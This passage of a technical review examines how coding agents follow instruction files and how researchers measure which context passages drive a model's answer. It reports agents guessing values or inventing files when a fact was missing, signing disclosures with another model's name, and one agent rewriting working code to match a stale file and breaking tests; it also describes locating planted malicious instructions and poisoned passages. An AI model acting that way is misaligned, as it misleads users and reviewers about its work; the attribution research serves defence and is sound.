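| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | No estimate | 0–33% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest compliance among four agents. The last column includes runs that had complied before any feedback.

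Much of the failure to follow the disclosure rule comes from agents not finding it. Quoting the rule raised compliance from 17% to 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It didn't help DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which complied in 23% of unaided runs and 20% of runs with the rule in its context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was able to follow the rule, though, since it reached 81% after feedback.

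The same was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, which ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs, 8% of runs with the quotation, and all 27 runs with feedback. GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 23 of its 25 unaided runs, so it had little room to improve. Since all four agents together opened a policy file only 12 times, GPT-5.5 must have complied at least 11 times without opening one. Someone who saw only the finished work could easily conclude that the agent had read the rule each time.

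Quoting the ban left three agents at 0% and raised GPT-5.5 only to 10%, so failure to find the rule can't explain the results for bans. But it is less clear that the agents did something wrong, because the user had asked for a fix, and an agent might reasonably prepare one and let the user decide whether to submit it. Yang and colleagues counted the prepared contribution as a submission, although nothing left the test environment. The samples were also small, and a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%.

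A visible sign of compliance can be misleading. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes disclosed AI use but signed the work as Claude. Yang and colleagues counted these false disclosures as violations, but a script that searched for any disclosure would have passed them.

The weak effect of the reminder suggests that mentioning the policy file in a project's agent context file won't reliably solve the problem. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists unexplained references to other files among the common mistakes in such files. One guide reviewed in the paper warns that Claude will often ignore a file if the instructions give only its path, and advises explaining when and why to read it. This is practitioners' advice, which dos Santos and colleagues didn't test.

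### Turning instructions into checking scripts

Few projects publish their agents' logs, but many publish the code those agents write. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of agent context files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 projects. Each commit was made while the matching version was in use.

The researchers turned the instructions into scripts in several steps:

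1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave a trace in the files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because running a style checker leaves nothing behind for a script to find.
2. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of artificial commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it.
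3. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on enough of them. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each script on the real commits that changed a relevant type of file. About half of the scripts had no such commit, which left 2,053 instructions.

Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some. If that pattern is right, a reviewer who checks a few rules learns little about the others, because those few could all happen to be rules that the agent always follows.

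There is little evidence for any single instruction. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, which can only give a result of 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at 0% or 100%. If an agent followed a rule 60% of the time, independently in each commit, five commits would all agree only about 9% of the time, so small numbers alone probably don't explain the split.

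However, the commits may not be independent. The scripts checked each changed file in full, including lines the agent hadn't touched, so an old violation in a file that agents often edit could make many commits fail even if every new line followed the rule.

One of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested for what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement. If an instruction said to give test files clear names "such as test_login.py", a script might reject every other name, which would make agents look less compliant than they were. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62.3% of accepted scripts reported compliance for a commit that contained nothing relevant. The researchers filtered out many such cases by file type, but they couldn't calculate the combined effect of the two kinds of error. The result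 is good evidence that many written instructions have no visible effect on the code, but the verdict on a particular instruction needs a manual check.

### Rules that agents would have followed anyway

Voria and colleagues had no record of what the agents would have done without each instruction. An agent that uses descriptive variable names when a context file asks for them might have used them anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, addressed this by running coding tasks with rules withheld to see what models did by default. They then separately scored the rules that went against those defaults.

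Across 60 tasks, twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all the rules that applied, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. The overall score includes the rules that went against defaults, which made up about half of the verdicts, so the gap between those rules and all the others was around 12 points. The exact size is uncertain, because the researchers assigned some of the labels by judgement and a language model helped decide most verdicts.

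Knowledge from training causes a similar problem when the document contains facts instead of rules. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update programs for software libraries that the researchers had invented. Without the libraries' documentation, no model met any of the 12 requirements in 154 trials. With the facts in the prompt, models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials. The models had learned nothing useful about these libraries in training, so success depended on the text.

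In tests on well-known public projects, which the models had probably encountered in training, the files that agents read no longer predicted whether the agents succeeded. An agent may already know what it needs from a file it hasn't opened. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a method based only on read logs will overstate the number of missing facts by exactly the number of those facts the model already knows.

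Finished work also doesn't prove that the agent had the facts it needed. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld a necessary fact, agents often invented a file or guessed a value and carried on. Some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, and others never did. A project that relies on agents to report missing documents will therefore get very different results depending on the model.

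### One rule with no natural baseline

A cleaner test uses a rule that no agent would follow by accident. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a configuration file to tell agents to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the instruction, so any appearance in other sessions was a response to the file.

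McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, varying the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of instruction files and whether there was a contradictory instruction. The results below come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one project.

| What changed | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Five positions from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
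| Number of files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was large enough to distinguish from chance. For length and contradiction, a further statistical test favoured no effect. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and does not rule out effects of up to about six percentage points.

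Dos Santos and colleagues found that 42 of the 100 popular projects they examined had a file that was too long by their measure. They quote Anthropic's documentation, which recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's experiment doesn't support that reason for shortening a file, at least up to 500 lines. But he tested one short, easily understood rule surrounded by ordinary project guidance, and a model could still follow 500 lines of demanding rules less reliably than 25.

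The task made a bigger difference. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page, but to 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. If an agent starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, ten more functions at that rate would bring it down to about 63%. The decline was uneven. Much of it came in the first few functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs to be confirmed by another experiment.

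These partial failures show that the agent found the rule but didn't follow it consistently, which a simple pass or fail would hide. If the comment appears in the first three functions and is missing from the fourth, the agent must have received the instruction, so opening the file again wouldn't necessarily help.

### Moving a fact or adding more rules

Concern about the position of information in a model's context goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which tested whether models could answer questions from several documents supplied together. According to McMillan, accuracy was highest when the relevant information came at the start or end and fell when it was in the middle. The models tested are now several generations old, and results on newer ones are less uniform.

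Mohammadi and colleagues moved a necessary fact away from the code that the model had to change. The model used the fact as reliably at the far end of a 128,000-character context as right beside the code. When they removed the fact, the model failed only the part of the work that depended on it. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, the context was about 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model.

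*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested much longer contexts. Eliav used a program to generate an encyclopaedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that a model could know the answers only from the text. Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of questions about stated facts correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored between 93% and 100%, depending on how the facts were formatted, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell to between 67% and 87%. No format was consistently best. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly when the facts were in plain text, and 82% to 87% when the same facts were in the other three formats.

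A model that can't retrieve a fact may tell the user. When the encyclopaedia was in Markdown, a simple markup format, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information. A user can notice such a reply, but nothing in a summary shows that it has left out a clause.

These results seem to conflict with the school maths test described earlier, in which one model almost always failed when the problem was in the middle of the context, but the tasks were different. Eliav asked for a fact about a named object, so the question identified what to look for. In the maths test, the problem to be solved was buried among similar problems. Current models may be good at retrieving a fact that the question identifies and worse at working out which of many similar passages to act on. Someone testing an agent on a long contract would be safer including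 several similar clauses than hiding one odd sentence in unrelated text.

The number of rules also affects whether models follow them. In another experiment, Eliav asked models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often an essay obeyed all of them.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
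|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a single mistake means an essay is no longer perfect. But with 80 rules, none of Sonnet 5's essays were perfect. About 60% would have been if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten and its mistakes had been independent. The model therefore seems to have followed individual rules less reliably as their number grew.

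When a model fails to write a short essay that includes dozens of required words, avoids dozens of others and keeps to a word limit, the failure doesn't show that it overlooked a rule. The task is hard even for a writer who has the whole list in mind. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) avoids this problem by using rules that can't interfere with one another. Under each rule, the model must replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can determine the correct output for every word. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That model is from 2024, so the number is out of date, but the same test would give a fairer measure than the essay of how many instructions a current model can apply at once.

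### Instructions that agents follow against the evidence

An agent may also read two passages that disagree and act on only one. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that conflicted with working code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when doing so produced worse code. Such conflicts can easily arise because teams change their code and forget to update the instructions.

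Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested agents on 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with print while all the existing code used Python's logging system. Other projects reversed the two, so a model's preference for logging could not explain the overall result. The researchers asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project.

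In 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. It had evidently read the existing code and decided not to copy it, but a reviewer who saw only the new code might have concluded that the agent never read the existing code.

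Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it also changed existing code to fit the instruction file, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before. For a team with an outdated instruction file, this is worse than having the agent ignore the file.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code if the documentation disagreed with it, and to report any inconsistencies. In another 160 runs, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and neither agent rewrote existing code to match the outdated file. The projects and their instruction files were unchanged, so the agents' earlier choices weren't due to an inability to find or copy the conventions in the code.

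The researchers attribute the original behaviour to how models rank their inputs. Models receive the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train them to give less authority so that text in a web page or file can't take control of them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The agents may instead have assumed that the file described a standard the team wanted to move towards, which is often true in real projects. The added sentence would resolve the conflict under either explanation, so its effect doesn't distinguish them. Supplying the same conventions through a tool, in the same words, would better test whether the source of the text matters.

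With the added sentence, Codex CLI reported the conflicts in all 80 runs, so it could find them when told to look. In the 60 earlier runs in which it followed the file and said nothing, it may have noticed the difference and considered it unimportant, or it may never have compared the two. The finished code would look the same either way, and the later runs don't show which happened.

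## Measuring influence by deleting passages

Researchers can test whether an agent's output depended on a passage by removing the passage and running the model again, which they call ablation. This test is more direct than checking the agent's log or finished work, neither of which proves dependence. Most ablation methods need the probability that the model assigns to its output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate this probability, but many commercial services don't provide it.

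*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the passages that cause a model to make a statement from those that support the statement. Suppose an agent misreads the notice clause and writes "two months" where the lease requires three. A search for supporting text would fail, because the lease contains no two-month notice period. Deleting the clause would probably still change the answer, and that change would identify the clause as the text the agent misread.

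### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, leave-one-out, gives each passage the score D(c), the fall in the log-probability of the original answer when that passage is missing. The model doesn't have to write a new answer each time. In examples, the fall in the probability itself is easier to follow:

LOO(c) = P(Y | C) − P(Y | C without c)

Both versions rank the passages in the same order. Each requires one run with the full context and one more for each passage, so a lease with 800 sentences needs 801 runs.

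Leave-one-out works well when a fact appears once. Contracts often repeat facts, though. Suppose a supply contract states a 30-day payment term in the body and again in a schedule, and someone asks a model how long the buyer has to pay. The probabilities here are invented:

| Sentences in the context | Probability of "30 days" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 |
| Either one alone | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

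Deleting either sentence alone lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, so each gets a score of 0.01 and meets the definition of an ignored passage. But deleting both lowers the probability by 0.88, to 0.10, so the answer depends almost entirely on the pair.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this situation on a larger scale in *TracLLM*. They inserted a malicious instruction at five places in documents of more than 10,000 words, then used several methods to find the passages that caused the model's wrong answer. Only about a fifth of the passages that leave-one-out selected contained the instruction. Deleting one copy left four others, any of which could produce the same answer.

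A newer comparison found the same weakness with ordinary evidence. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text, using 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence. They trained a tool to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights. On 20 of 24 models, the tool's top-ranked passage matched the human markings more often than leave-one-out's did. The two methods were roughly level when deleting a single passage could change the answer, but leave-one-out fell behind when the evidence had a duplicate or the model could answer without the document. This is only indirect evidence about influence, because the human markings show which passages are relevant to the question, and a model may have used others.

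Redundancy can also distort benchmarks for comparing methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators identified the correct evidence by masking one part of a page at a time and discarding ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions checked, this procedure kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once and 37% of those with a second copy. A method that handles duplicates badly would therefore look better on this benchmark than on a repetitive contract.

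One way to handle duplicates is to give the model each passage on its own and measure the probability of the original answer. In the example, either sentence alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.97. But this test fails when the model needs two passages together. If a lease requires notice of "the Standard Period" on page 31 and defines that period as three months on page 2, the model needs both sentences to work out how much notice is required.

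### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, covers both situations by testing a passage alongside every possible combination of the others. Let v(S) be the probability of the original answer when the context contains only the passages in set S. With n passages in total, the score of passage c is

Shapley(c) = sum over every set S without c of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with c) − v(S)]

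Here |S| is the number of passages in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the passages in S, and no others, come before c. The formula therefore gives the average effect of adding c when the passages are added to an empty context one by one, in random order.

With the two contract sentences, there are only two orders. If a sentence enters first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.97, a gain of 0.87. If it enters second, it adds 0.01. The average is

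(0.87 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.44

Each sentence gets 0.44, and the scores add up to the 0.88 that the pair contributes. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) gives the requirement that documents' scores add up to the total effect as one of the conditions that define the Shapley value. Documents that contribute equally to every combination must also receive equal scores, and a document that never adds anything must receive zero.

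A Shapley value doesn't show how passages work together. Suppose the model gives "three months" a probability of 0.90 with both lease sentences and 0.10 with only one or neither. Each lease sentence then has a Shapley value of 0.40, close to the 0.44 of each contract sentence. Yet a high probability requires both lease sentences, while either contract sentence is enough. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.80 to each lease sentence and 0.01 to each contract sentence, so its results are worth reporting even after calculating Shapley values.

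The number of combinations doubles with each extra passage and exceeds a million at 20. Researchers therefore usually average results over a sample of the possible orders, which makes the scores less reliable when the sample is small. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to decide what to remove from a context, found leave-one-out less accurate and less robust, but a reasonable choice when computing power is limited.

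*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation in another way. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and a program then calculates exact Shapley values from the ratings. This suits the paper's purpose of dividing credit among sources in AI search. But the ratings measure support, so a source can score well even if the model that wrote the answer never used it.

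There is also disagreement over whether duplicates should get any credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, a method that credits a passage only for what the remaining context doesn't supply. Under that rule, neither contract sentence gets much credit, because each makes the other unnecessary. The rule is sensible for finding information that appears only once, but it would be a poor way to find neglected passages, because a fact the model relied on could look unused if the contract repeats it.

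### Random deletions and ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024, along with the term "context attribution". Instead of testing passages one at a time, it deletes many at random and estimates each one's effect from the combined results:

1. Split the context into n passages, usually sentences, and keep the original answer.
2. Draw a random mask, a list of n ones and zeros in which each is equally likely. Delete the passages marked 0.
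3. Calculate the probability p of the original answer given the remaining text.
4. Convert p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat the last three steps with new masks, for example 32 times.
6. Find the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b that best predict the logits from the masks:

   logit ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

   where mᵢ is 1 if passage i was in the context and 0 if it was not.
7. Use each passage's weight as its attribution score.

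The logit is needed because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so a small number of masks is sufficient if the answer depends on only a few passages. In one of the 2024 examples, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect.

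For the contract, the logits are 3.89 with both sentences, 3.48 with one and −2.20 with neither. Fitting the formula to all four possible masks, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of about 3.0. ContextCite can therefore detect the influence of both copies, which leave-one-out misses. But the fitted formula predicts a 29% probability of "30 days" with neither sentence, when the true figure is 10%. A formula that adds up separate effects can't represent a situation where either sentence is enough and the second adds almost nothing.

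More copies make the problem worse. If a contract states the term five times, a random mask removes all five copies only once in 32 draws on average. With 32 masks, there is about a 36% chance that none removes all five. The probability of "30 days" would then stay high under every mask, and the fit would provide no evidence that the answer depends on those sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite by deleting the highest-scoring passages and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. On two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention and gradients.

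Newer tests support part of this result. Trinh and colleagues repeated the second check on two Qwen3 models and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.96 on three datasets, so the scores still predicted the effects of deletion well. They note that the check favours ContextCite because it gets its weights by fitting the same kind of data. Cheng and colleagues found that ContextCite with 128 masks was more accurate than their own tool on two of eight models. It also took roughly 70 to 90 times as long, on inputs with a median length of only 1,190 tokens.

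### How AttriBoT and TracLLM reduce the cost

AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores:

- **Stored calculations.** Information in a transformer flows only forwards, so deleting page 31 doesn't affect the calculations for pages 1 to 30. The software can store and reuse them. This halves the work in theory and made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
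- **Paragraphs before sentences.** The software first deletes whole paragraphs, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On one dataset, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates how probable the large model's answer is. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion. For a model with 1 billion, the correlation was 0.88.

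Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and scoring a context took less time than writing the answer. But the shortcuts can hide influence. If the payment term appears in two sections, deleting either section has little effect, so the software may discard both before it tests any sentence in them. A smaller model may also have learned fewer facts in training, so it may need a passage that the large one could do without, and its scores would exaggerate that passage's influence. Abbas and colleagues found that, within one model family, the share of answers that came from knowledge stored in the model's weights rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

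TracLLM, from 2025, is a search procedure that can use Shapley values or other scores. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until only single passages remain, which takes about six rounds. The software can also average just the largest fifth of the gains measured for each group, because a passage that affects the output only in combination with others adds little in most of the orders in which passages can be added. It can also combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score that any of them gives a passage.

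Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the documents with planted instructions and also collections in which an attacker had inserted false passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Precision, false passages | Seconds per document with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21% | 24–34% | 182–464 |
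| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 75–87% | 4–5 |
| Shapley, sampled orders | 68–79% | 71–82% | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 72–90% | 74–83% | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 78–89% | 359–645 |

TracLLM did best overall, but testing each passage alone was almost as accurate on the planted instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. Testing passages alone worked this well because each planted instruction in the experiment could produce the wrong answer by itself. It would do worse on a contract where the answer depends on a clause and a definition together.

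Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, provided the search returns at least as many passages as are responsible. In the first case, the answer appears only when all the responsible passages are present. In the second, any one of them is enough. Real answers often fall between these cases, for example when the model needs a definition and either of two copies of a clause.

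These tools are better at finding influential passages than at finding unused ones. When TracLLM combines methods, it gives a score of zero to every passage outside its final selection, including passages it tested only as part of a large group. A zero from ContextCite may likewise mean that the penalty removed a small effect. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score with a guarantee, which is closer to what a search for unused passages needs. Even exact leave-one-out scores would be near zero for both contract sentences.

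### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose 30 days is such a common payment term that the model would answer "30 days" with a probability of 0.95 without either sentence. The other probabilities stay the same. The scores then change as follows:

| Measurement | Probability with neither sentence: 0.10 | Probability with neither sentence: 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each sentence | 0.01 | 0.01 |
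| Shapley value, each sentence | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| Fall when both are deleted | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Weight in the linear fit, each sentence | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The leave-one-out score was already close to zero because of the duplicate. With a single copy, it would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.02. No method that deletes text can avoid this, because the fact remains in the model's weights after the sentence is removed from the context.

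In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of in-weight knowledge by adding it through fine-tuning, or further training, on a collection of documents. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages of context, three from that collection and three from another that they left out of the training. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, using ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method, TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context. When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42% to 77% and Qwen3 8B's from 54% to 97%.

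The study judges a method by whether its highest-scoring passages help the model answer correctly. It starts from the gain that the context provides:

gain = accuracy with the full context − accuracy with no context

It then measures sufficiency and necessity for the k highest-scoring passages:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain

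In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50% of questions correctly with no context and 80% with all six passages, a gain of 30 points. With only the top two passages it scores 77%, a gain of 27 points, so their sufficiency is 27/30, or 0.9. Removing those two lowers the score from 80% to 71%, a loss of 9 points, so their necessity is 9/30, or 0.3. The top two passages are enough to produce most of the gain, but the other four can produce much of it without them.

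The results on the original models often had this pattern. For Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. Those three could produce the whole gain on their own, but the remaining three could produce more than half of it on their own. A test that only deleted the top three, without also trying them alone, would have underestimated how much they could contribute.

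Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Trinh and colleagues measured the agreement between passage rankings before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top positions count most. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest figures are barely above chance. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shifted downwards after training, as in the contract example, while those from TokenShapley changed little.

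Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the value of the knowledge in a passage. If it is meant to measure the effect of deleting the passage, the score should change, because the model now depends less on the text. In practice, someone might use a low score as a reason to discard a document that readers need in order to check the answer.

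Trinh and colleagues also used each method's scores to predict whether a passage's information came from the context or from training. They used only questions that the model had learned to answer through fine-tuning. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is weak evidence against the methods, because they weren't built to make that distinction and the researchers had to devise rules for turning scores into predictions. The correct labels also recorded only which collection a passage came from, and a model may have used the context for a fact that it had also learned in training.

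Abbas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing whether attribution scores could identify the answers that their experiment with false facts had traced to memory. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. The most effective approach, which averaged 0.79, removed all the passages and measured how much the model's prediction changed at the disputed word.

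Even that comparison tests what the model knows more reliably than what it used. Abbas and colleagues examined 220 answers that one model could have given without any passages, and in 191 of them the model followed the altered text. Answers from memory were also uncommon, so at best only 45% of the answers that the detector flagged had come from memory. That may be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check, but not for labelling answers automatically.

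### A procedure for finding unused passages

Someone who suspects that a model has neglected part of a document can combine these tests, because each one compensates for a weakness in another:

1. **Choose the output to measure.** Pick the word or number that matters, such as "30" in the answer about payment. Keep the question and the general instructions in every run. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* warns that deleting the question disrupts the output so much that it can receive almost all the credit.
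2. **Get a no-document baseline.** Ask the question without the document. If the model gives the same answer, deletion tests will reveal little, and the replacement test below matters most.
3. **Delete passages singly.** Remove whole sentences or clauses, since a cut inside a sentence can also change how the remaining text divides into tokens. Check that what remains still makes sense. If "They must pay within 30 days" follows a deleted sentence about the buyers, "they" may now refer to the sellers.
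4. **Delete passages in groups.** Search the document for other statements of the same fact, including tables, schedules and summaries, and remove them all together. Then delete whole sections, in case the search missed a copy with different wording.
5. **Replace the passage with a contradictory version.** Change "30 days" to "45 days" everywhere it appears. Keep the new value plausible, since models fall back on memory more often when the change is large.
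6. **Repeat the runs.** A model can give different answers to identical inputs, so run the original document several times as well and compare the rates.

The tester has to replace the original value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage could describe an event in 2029 under a title that gave the year as 2016. The original value was still visible in a title or in the question in 31% to 95% of the cases that they had attributed to memory. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rates. A tester could make the same mistake with a contract by changing the payment clause but missing a worked example in which the due date is 30 days after the invoice date.

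Repeated runs are especially important when a service doesn't provide probabilities, because the tester then has to count how often the answer changes. If the answer stays the same in ten runs after a deletion, the true rate of change could still be as high as 31%. For longer answers, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing each new output with the original using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. But BLEU can miss an important change, such as "two months" in place of "three months" in a letter, because the wording is nearly the same.

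The combined results distinguish several situations that a single deletion would confuse:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Deleting one passage changes the answer | The answer depended on that passage |
| Deleting one copy has no effect, but deleting all copies changes the answer | The model used the fact, and one copy was enough |
| Deleting all copies has no effect, but the answer follows the contradictory version | The model knows the fact but gives the document priority when they conflict |
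| Deleting all copies has no effect, and the answer doesn't follow the contradictory version | The answer came from in-weight knowledge, or the model rejected the false value |
| No deletion or replacement has an effect, but the model can't answer without the document | The tester has probably missed another copy |

In the third result, the switch to "45 days" shows that the model was able to use the clause. But the original document matched what the model had learned in training, so the model may have answered "30 days" from memory in the original run and used the document only when the two disagreed. The replacement test therefore shows that the model would respond to an unusual payment term, which is often more important to know about an agent that handles contracts.

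A low leave-one-out score means only that this model would assign this output about the same probability if the passage were removed and the rest of the context stayed the same. The passage may still be relevant or even essential. It may duplicate another passage, repeat something the model learned in training, or affect a part of the answer that the tester didn't measure.

Passages with negative scores also need attention. Suppose the contract mentions that an earlier agreement allowed 45 days, and deleting that sentence raises the probability of "30 days" from 0.90 to 0.97, giving the sentence a score of −0.07. The sentence made the correct answer less likely, but a tool that lists only the highest scores would omit it because it ranks below passages that had no effect.

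## Measuring influence inside the model

Deletion tests are slow because each run shows the effect of only one change to the document. But a single run produces many intermediate values, including the attention weights and a vector for every token, and several methods use these to score every passage at once. These methods need an open-weight model and software that exposes its internal values, which commercial services don't provide. A tester can instead give a commercial model's answer to an open model and measure each passage's influence on that answer there, but the scores then describe the open model.

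### Averaged attention weights

Attention weights set how much each position in the text takes from the others, so they are an obvious place to look for influence. The simplest method averages them:

A(i) = average attention weight on token i, over all heads, layers and output tokens

A passage's score is the average of A(i) over its tokens. Suppose a model with only two heads is about to write "three" in the tenant's letter:

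| Token in the lease | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three" in the notice clause | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Full stop at the end of the clause | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that attention concentrates on a few tokens such as full stops, so a full stop can score higher than the word the model needs. They suspect that models use these tokens to collect information from the rest of the sentence. If so, a word such as "three" could score near zero even though its meaning reached the answer through the full stop. A near-zero average attention score therefore shows only that the output took little from the passage directly.

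A high weight can mislead too, because attention multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vector may be tiny. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this:

contribution of token j = attention weight × (length of j's vector ÷ length of the whole update) × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token of a document and 0.2 to a word in the notice clause. Their vectors point the same way, but the first token's vector has a length of 0.1 and the word's has a length of 4. The first token adds 0.08 to the update and the word adds 0.80, so the first token receives 80% of the attention but contributes only 9% of the update.

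Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. The texts were at most 512 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how well either measure works on a forty-page lease.

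### Attention rollout

Information can reach the output through a chain of tokens, and attention rollout tries to follow the chain. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced the method, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers:

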